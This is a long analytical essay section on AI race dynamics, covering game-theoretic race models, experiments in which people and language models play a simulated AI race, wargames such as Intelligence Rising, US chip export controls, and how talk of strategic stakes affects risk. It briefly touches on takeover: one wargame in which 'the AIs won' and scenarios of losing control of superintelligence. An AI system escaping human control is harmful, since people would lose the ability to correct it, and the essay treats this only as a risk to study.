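*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Legal penalties would change the payoffs, so firms under the same law could slow down even at hazard levels where self-interest alone would lead them to race. But a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason resembles the saviour premium, and it is much weaker if those states would slow down too.

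## How people, AI models and wargame players behave in race games

Race models assume that players work out what their rivals will do and adjust to fairly small changes in incentives. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this, one with people and one with language models. Both used a version of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*.

### The evolutionary race game

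Players race to complete a fixed number of development steps and win a prize. In every round, each player chooses SAFE, which moves it one step, or UNSAFE, which moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Safe development costs more, and a safe player earns less from that round's sales if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe player risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. Its chance of a setback is *p* if it is unsafe in every round and *p*/2 if it is unsafe in half of them.

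Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which a population of players gradually copies whichever strategies earn the most, rather than calculating an equilibrium. A player can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means starting safe and then repeating the rival's last move.

Suppose the prize is worth far more than the sales along the way. Two safe players split it. Two unsafe players also split it, but they get it *s* times as fast, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. The model counts payoffs per round, so the players are better off all being safe when

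*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

For safety to spread, though, it also has to hold up against unsafe rivals, who finish first and take the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be always safe or always unsafe, safety pays better only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If *s* is 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the players race and gain from it. Above 0.78, they tend to be safe without any regulation. In between, they race even though they would all do better if they were all safe. This middle range is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 0.67 and a stag hunt above that.

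Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should restrain such a race only in the middle range, and that restraining it outside that range could do harm. The thresholds stay the same if all the racers share a setback. But the payoffs include only the racers' own gains and losses, so the advice doesn't apply to a disaster that also hurts the public.

The results change when the prize is so distant that sales in each round matter more than the prize. Safe strategies then usually spread on their own, and if setbacks are unlikely, the players would earn more by being less cautious.

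Adding teams widens the middle range, because at least one team is then more likely to be always unsafe and win. Uneven competition has the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks where a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play is much less common in these networks, and regulators might be able to influence everyone by focusing on the few well-connected players.

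### What people did

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average.

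Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and they then lost everything they had earned in the race. If they had been unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

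The table shows a player's expected points from always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, in which two players who trust each other should both be safe. But a player who can change their choice from round to round needs only one unsafe move to win the whole prize against a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 to 99.

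Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but both groups chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time. They also expected a taste for risk to predict unsafe choices. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but their pick did not predict how they played.

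The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time. Race models predict a difference in this direction, but South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of maximum risk.

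The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, this association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that it may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

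The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just been safe, each step behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of choosing unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out how the player opened the race. After an unsafe move of their own, players were instead somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again if they were ahead. Position predicted behaviour better than taste for risk did, mainly because taste for risk predicted almost nothing.

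These results fit models in which restraint depends on what a player sees its rival doing, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They fit less well with models in which players respond closely to the level of risk. The evolutionary model, if its players reliably copy more successful players, predicts almost entirely unsafe play when the risk is 10 per cent and almost no unsafe play when it is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the data by assuming that payoffs influence people only weakly.

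### A setback that spares the loser

In most race models a disaster hurts everyone, just as a global catastrophe would hurt countries that lost the race. In this experiment, however, a player could avoid a setback by losing. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, losing was a good strategy against a rival who was always unsafe. By playing safe in the first round and then matching the rival, a player stayed half a step behind and earned about 17 points over nine rounds, with no risk. Being unsafe throughout would have led to a tie and an expected 7 points.

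This also makes the experiment a poor test of the frustrated laggard, the state that gambles because it expects losing to be almost as bad as a disaster. A participant who fell behind lost the chance to win a £2 prize but was then safe from the setback.

Gan divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting of the future, danger to others, and the contest itself. Only the contest remains in a 20-minute game where a setback hurts just the player who took the risk. People still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Adding harm to others could raise or lower that rate. Participants might ignore other people's losses, as profit-seeking firms do in the models, or they might be more careful to avoid hurting anyone.

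### What language models did

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 per cent for people.

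The next table compares unsafe choices at each level of risk. The second column shows what the evolutionary model predicts when its players reliably copy successful players.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary model | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% | 15% | 57% | 54% |

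The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models responded to it erratically or hardly at all. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory at the two extremes, making unsafe moves nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

People varied far more than any of the language models. Pham and colleagues grouped the races by how they unfolded and found 11 common patterns. The human participants produced all 11, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

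A language model can also match the human average while playing quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 per cent was close to the human figure, but it responded little to its opponent. In a statistical model that predicts each choice from five facts about the race, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Researchers who used language models as stand-ins for people in race experiments could therefore get very different results depending on which model they chose.

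Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues had several models play under each of six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gambles that people picked before their race measured an existing preference, so they are not equivalent to these instructions.

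It isn't clear how well the seven language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The main comparison also used only 60 player records for each model.

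Two of the OpenAI models also played in larger groups, which tests the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs in each round also changed with that number, so the results are weak evidence against the prediction.

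In these larger races, GPT-5-nano's behaviour varied with its position. Without a description of the executive, it was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With the boldest descriptions, it was unsafe more often when leading, at 63 per cent, than when last, at 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect that in this case unsafe play produced the lead, since a player that is often unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in front.

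### Predictions that nobody has tested this way

Neither experiment shows what happens when enmity changes. On the Oxford scale, the payoffs in the human experiment amount to an enmity of about 0.9 in every group, because a winner got well over 100 points, a loser usually got fewer than 20 and a player who had a setback got none. Researchers could lower enmity by giving the loser part of the prize, which would also test the idea behind the Windfall Clause. Pham and colleagues describe instructions that present the executive as either cooperative or adversarial, but report no results for either version.

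The predictions about information and capability are also untested. Participants could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so there was no private-information group for comparison. They started level and with identical abilities, so any lead came from earlier unsafe choices. In the Oxford model, by contrast, the leader is ahead because it is more capable, and it can use its lead to be safer. Luck played no part in who finished first, so the experiment could not test decisiveness either.

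### Wargames

Wargames give players a more detailed situation and a rival they may already distrust. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, participants act as the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024, its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile.

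Those lessons agree with the race models, but they are the impressions of people who ran the game and knew what it was meant to teach, and no comparison group played under different rules. The roles can also largely determine the outcome in advance. In two sessions of another exercise, according to one player, humans won easily when the United States was cautious and competent enough to lead a pause, and the AIs won easily when China had those qualities instead, because China had less leverage.

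The players in such exercises are at least more like the people who make these decisions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The team's decision is some evidence of how experienced people might act under pressure, but the higher chance of an invasion was the moderator's judgement, so it isn't evidence of how China would respond.

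## What the models predict about chip export controls, and what the controls have done

Export controls on AI chips widen the capability gap and may raise the rival's enmity. They can also reduce the number of serious competitors and change what each side knows about the other's computing power. These effects have different weights in different race models, so a control that lowers disaster risk in one model can raise it in another.

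### A wider gap against greater enmity

In the Oxford model with public information, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity (*gap*/*e*). A control therefore makes the race safer only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. For example, if the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the safety level is 0.5. A control that widens the gap to 0.5 but raises enmity to 1 leaves the safety level at 0.5.

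If the United States is ahead, China's enmity is the one that matters, and American controls are more likely to raise China's enmity than America's.

Resentment can lower the safety level only so far, however, because enmity can't exceed 1 in the model, so the safety level never falls below the gap. In the example, any control that widened the gap beyond 0.5 would make the race safer, however much China resented it. If China already considered an American victory as bad as a disaster, its enmity couldn't rise, so any widening of the gap would help until the leader was fully safe.

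Luck makes the break-even harder to reach. With a decisiveness of 5, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues give a disaster risk of 25 per cent at a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6. At a gap of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 47 per cent. The gap would have to reach about 0.89, almost three times its original size, to bring the risk back down to 25 per cent. The weaker state now wins sometimes, so its own precautions matter, and the extra enmity cuts its safety level from 0.64 to 0.29. (This calculation raises both states' enmity, because their model gives both the same value.)

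All of this assumes China is in second place. If the players are companies, the top two may both be American, and slowing a Chinese company in third place wouldn't make the leader more careful.

### Making a rival pay more for computing power

A control can also work like a higher price. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model players who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Three numbers determine how hard safety is to achieve:

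- *α* is how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it.
- *β* is how quickly performance improves with the computing power spent on it.
- *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

A high *θ* means a large safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

If two identical players face the same price, raising it makes a disaster less likely only when

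*θ* > *α*/*β*

Under this condition, a player that doubles its spending on both safety and performance ends up with a less safe system, because the added performance creates more danger than the added safety work removes. Expensive computing power then improves safety by holding performance back. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the condition requires *θ* to be above 1.

An export control raises the price for only one player. But if the players start out identical, a small increase for one has half the effect of the same increase for both, so the control helps under the same condition as an increase for both.

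When one player is better at turning computing power into performance, the effect again depends on *θ*. If *θ* is high, giving cheaper computing power to the stronger player is safer than giving it to the weaker one, though giving it to neither is safer still. That favours a control on the weaker player. If *θ* is low and either player could cause a disaster, widening the gap can make the race more dangerous, because it leads the weaker player to skimp on safety.

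Jensen and colleagues find, however, that a very large advantage can reduce the risk almost to zero. If one player's computing power is cheap enough, nobody else can compete and that player can concentrate on safety. The researchers warn against using this extreme case to justify moderate policies, which can increase the risk.

The models also give a reason to question the argument that the United States should be ahead because it would be more careful. Helping a player that is only somewhat more aware of the difficulty of safety often increases the risk. If the players differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the one that fears it less, because that player would cut more corners than the other if it were behind.

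These results come from solving the model at many parameter values, not from proofs. Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI, so the model can't show which side of the condition the real race is on.

### A rival that is behind but can still act

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an export control reduces the danger if it leaves the laggard unable to gamble, but increases it if the laggard can still gamble. In the earlier example, two tied states with an enmity of 0.5 faced a total disaster risk of 6.8 per cent. If a control left one of them behind and raised enmity to 0.9, the risk would rise to 41 per cent. To stop the laggard from gambling at that level of enmity, the control would also have to weaken the laggard's technology enough to cut the chance that each deployment ends the race from 14 per cent to about 12 per cent.

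Developers need chips both to train AI systems and to run them, so a shortage limits how widely a laggard can use the systems it already has. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. If controls delay a country's next system more than they limit its present one, they could create the frustrated laggard in the game-theoretic model. This is a serious concern only if the present system is powerful enough to win a lasting advantage.

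### Whether the leader spends its lead on safety

A longer lead gives the leader time for safety work, but the leader may not use it that way. The results of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concern firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think they might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the paper's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down partly because its rival will slow down too. A rival whose speed is set by its chip supply can't offer to slow down in return.

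The leader will then slow down only if the hazard is above the higher of the model's two cutoffs, which were 5 and 15 per cent a year in the earlier example. So a control can make slowing down less risky for the leader without giving it enough reason to do so. The same problem exists within the United States, where a company that pauses may lose ground to other American companies no matter how far behind China is.

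Gan (2026) calculates how much time a lead might provide in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In this model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months.

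When a follower can catch up quickly, the other side has little time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that deterring the better-equipped follower from cheating on a pause would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is a better argument for controls than anything in the Oxford model, because it applies even if the goal is an agreement.

The model also shows why controls may do little at first. It assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so halving the follower's computing power would slow its own research by about 29 per cent. Its total progress would slow by only about 5 per cent, because most of that progress comes from copying. The effect grows as the follower gets closer to the leader and has to rely more on its own research. These numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements of either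 country.

Using the lead badly can also increase the danger. In the same scenario, a monthly cap on risk in the leading country makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its controls several times. In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, and it issued further restrictions a year later. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

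In January 2025, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration had also halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, but reversed that decision after three months.

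The US went further in relaxing its controls after Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in October 2025. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026, a new rule required officials to review such sales case by case rather than presume they would refuse them.

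The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips legally by renting them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be diverted to China.

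Even the licensed trade had stopped by then. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported the company's decision on 18 November. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identity and location. With so many changes in four years, nobody can estimate the controls' effect as if they were a single policy.

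### How large the computing gap is

Estimates of the gap in computing power vary with what they compare.

| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| World's largest AI data centre and Huawei's Horinger site | About 14 times |
| Computing power of the chips that Nvidia and Huawei produce | About 25 times |
| Capacity of all data centres, in gigawatts | About 2.3 times |

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI counted the cooling units at the Inner Mongolia site in satellite images, then used the count to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many chips they held. They estimated that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in the United States, could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 31 times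 as large as Horinger, even ignoring uncertainty about Colossus itself. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The chip production figure comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It overstates the gap between the countries, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips and Nvidia sells to the rest of the world. The capacity figures, 56 gigawatts for the United States and just over 24 for China, come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). They probably understate the gap in AI, since they include data centres built for ordinary computing and a gigawatt of older chips does less computing. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

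There is good evidence that the controls caused part of the gap. Huawei can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But these figures don't show how large the gap would have been without the controls, since Nvidia was already far ahead when they began.

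Race models use the gap in capability, but it is much harder to connect that gap to the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States had far more chips. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind, which suggests that Chinese models did not catch up, but also that an enormous advantage in chips had produced a lead of less than a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the November measures, puts the lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. That growth is a forecast, and the measures also include efforts by American companies to stop Chinese developers from training models on the output of American ones.

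### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese substitutes

Restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled and other restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is about five times the estimated capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by companies since the November rule, an early sign that the rule is having an effect.

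Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China has rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if the companies track this figure, they don't share it with the public or, apparently, the US government. Export controls on physical chips have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that for these controls to work, officials must be able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries. The controls don't give officials a way to do either.

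This also affects the information parameter. A leader that can't tell how much computing power its rival has can't be sure how far ahead it is, so it may not become more careful when its lead widens. The US government would learn more about China's supply if it required cloud companies to identify their customers, but would probably learn less if it pushed Chinese developers onto domestic chips. Less information can make a race between hostile rivals safer in the Oxford model, but it would make a pause harder to verify.

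Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage by using weaker Nvidia chips and domestic ones. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek has since turned to Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis reported that using them delayed the training of one DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install 160,000 newer Ascend chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. Meituan, another Chinese company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

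These cases show that Chinese chips can do the work, but not that China has enough of them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. It is also unclear how much of the substitution is due to the controls. China was already investing in its own chip industry, and the shortage gave companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

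### Lead time, leverage and resentment

Supporters of the controls argue first that they preserve the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that Huawei would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia produces only 25 times as much as Huawei. The case for restricting sales is strong if the aim is to keep the computing gap wide. Whether a wide gap makes the race safer depends on what the leader does with its advantage and how the rival responds.

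Controls might also limit the number of serious competitors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and argues that similar restrictions could keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Models in which more competitors mean more danger support the general idea. But China already has several advanced developers, and slowing them all doesn't remove any from the race. The argument is stronger for countries and groups that have not yet entered the race.

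The third argument is about bargaining power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the countries controlling the chip supply withhold the best chips from places that allow unsafe development. Access to chips could also be part of a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, where the leader gives the laggard something valuable in return for leaving the race. This can work only if the United States is willing to relax the controls when a rival complies. If the controls are intended to keep China behind no matter what it does, they give China no reason to slow down.

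Opponents reply that the controls use up this leverage. The less China depends on American chips, the less the United States can gain by withholding or offering them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who warn that Chinese companies will redesign their products to avoid American components. It also cites a Brookings article arguing that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. Hart reports that some Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Epoch AI, however, expected that Chinese developers would still prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. The leverage has probably shrunk, but a country with a severe chip shortage still has something to gain from a deal.

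China also has leverage. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to resume shipments of essential materials. By his account, China retaliated successfully. A control may therefore not last long enough to produce the gap that a model assumes.

Retaliation doesn't show how much enmity a government feels, because it may restrict exports to get a better deal without having changed its mind about how bad an American victory would be. Researchers have estimated the computing gap and, less directly, the capability gap, but nobody has measured how high China's enmity was in 2022 or how much the controls have raised it. Both sides of the debate therefore rely on an assumption about enmity, the *e* in *gap*/*e*. If China's enmity was already close to 1, the maximum, the controls could not have raised it much.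 If it was 0.3, they could have more than tripled it, and the gap would have had to grow by the same factor for the leader to remain equally careful.

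## What the models predict about talk of strategic stakes

Governments act on what they believe about a race, so talk of strategic stakes can change the risk of disaster by changing beliefs about enmity, how decisive winning would be, how far along a rival is, or how bad a disaster would be.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can come from existing rivalry or from the size of the advantage at stake. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. When the advantage is small, as with a new fighter jet, even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners, because losing would do them little harm. A politician who calls AI the key to lasting power can therefore raise enmity without expressing hostility toward China.

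### Danger and power in one message

People who warn about AI often say both that it is extremely dangerous and that whoever controls it will dominate everyone else. A small change to the Oxford model shows when the effects of these two claims cancel out.

In that model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Suppose a campaign convinces every team that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, so they now value it at −*d*. A team's choices stay the same if we add one number to all its payoffs, or divide them all by one positive number. Adding *d* gives 1 + *d*, 1 − *e* + *d* and 0. Dividing by 1 + *d* then gives

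1, 1 − *e*/(1 + *d*) and 0

These are the original payoffs with *e*/(1 + *d*) in place of *e*, so the teams behave as if that were their enmity, and the earlier formulas apply with the same substitution. Unless the race is already safe, a message lowers the risk only if it raises 1 + *d* by a larger proportion than it raises *e*.

The table applies this to two teams with a *µ* of 2, both of which believe the message.

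| Message | *e* | *d* | Effective enmity | Risk, public information | Risk, private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 27% | 21% |
| AI is dangerous | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 19% | 16% |
| AI is decisive for power | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 38% | 30% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 27% | 21% |

The combined message leaves the risk where it started, even though everyone who believes it is more afraid of a disaster than before.

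Talk of benefits that everyone would share lowers effective enmity, as talk of danger does. If people come to think that safe AI is worth an extra *b* to them whoever builds it, effective enmity falls to *e*/(1 + *b* + *d*). With *e* at 0.6 and both *b* and *d* at 0.5, effective enmity would be 0.3, and the risk would be about 14 per cent with either kind of information. Talk of benefits that only the winner would enjoy raises effective enmity.

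Some warnings that sound like they are about safety also raise *e* and not *d*. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 began with the misuse of advanced AI by anyone, then came to focus on misuse by China. Fear of what China would do with a working system gives a country a reason to hurry, whereas fear of an accident or of losing control gives it a reason to be careful.

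The formula also covers people who would rather risk a disaster than lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Anyone who takes the slogan literally has an *e* greater than 1 + *d*. Convincing them that a disaster would be worse than they think could bring their effective enmity below 1.

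### Hype about fast progress

When people say that AI will bring a "decisive" advantage, they usually mean that the winner could dominate everyone else. In a race model, that prospect counts as enmity because it makes losing worse. Decisiveness (*m*) is a separate parameter, and it would be low if luck largely determined who won, even if the prize were enormous.

Forecasts of fast, certain progress can raise perceived decisiveness. Two equally capable states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2(1 + *d*)/(*em*), where −*d* is the value they place on a disaster. If *m* is 5, *e* is 0.6 and *d* is 0, they choose 0.67. A campaign that raised *d* to 0.5 would lead them to take full precautions. If it also convinced them that *m* was 7.5, they would return to 0.67. If it raised *e* to 0.9 as well, they would choose 0.44, and the disaster risk would be 56 per cent, up from 33 per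 cent before the campaign.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about hype applies only to unfounded claims. A campaigner with good evidence that AI is advancing quickly can hardly leave it out, but fast progress across the field doesn't imply that a developer can reliably beat a rival by investing slightly more.

Beliefs about a rival's beliefs could matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, as an extension of their model, that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it doesn't think so itself. An American official's claim that small leads will settle the race could then affect Chinese policy even if it convinced no one in China.

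### A message that only one side believes

The calculations so far assume that both sides believe the message. American speeches would change the risk mainly through their effect on China if China is in second place, capabilities are public, and luck plays no role.

When luck matters, a message that only one side believes can make both sides less careful. Suppose two equally capable states each have an enmity of 0.6 and *m* is 5, so both choose a safety level of 0.67. If a speech raises one state's enmity to 0.9, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that its safety level falls to about 0.51. The other state's safety level falls to about 0.56 because its rival is now more reckless, even though its own enmity has not changed. The disaster risk rises from 33 to 47 per cent.

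A common message is that AI is dangerous and that America must dominate it. An American who tells Congress this may persuade it of both claims. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to take the second claim seriously, but they may suspect that the first is an attempt to slow them down.

Katzke and Futerman cite as an example Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he proposed that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They argue that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports a Chinese reaction of this kind. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a participant said the American AI Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This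 is one person's account, but it concerns the people whose work would raise *d* in China. Warnings from inside the country, such as the November 2026 essay on AI risk in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, are probably more persuasive there than American ones.

### Who people think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults in which 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent said the United States was. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure. CAISI had estimated a month or two earlier that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

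In the Oxford model, a leading team that wrongly thinks it is behind takes needless risks. If it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, it should choose a safety level of 0.5. If it believes it is behind by 0.3, it will choose 0.2, the model's level for a team in second place. It still wins, but with a disaster risk of 80 per cent instead of 50. American officials made a mistake of this kind about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Today's officials probably know more about Chinese AI than the public does, but voters' beliefs can still affect what a government does.

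A country's beliefs about its rival can also decide whether it builds superintelligence at all. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It considers that just as bad as losing control, because China would either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence in this case, but would hold back if it put the chance of China building it at 5 per cent. Exaggerating China's progress could therefore change the decision even if the government fully accepted the warnings about losing control.

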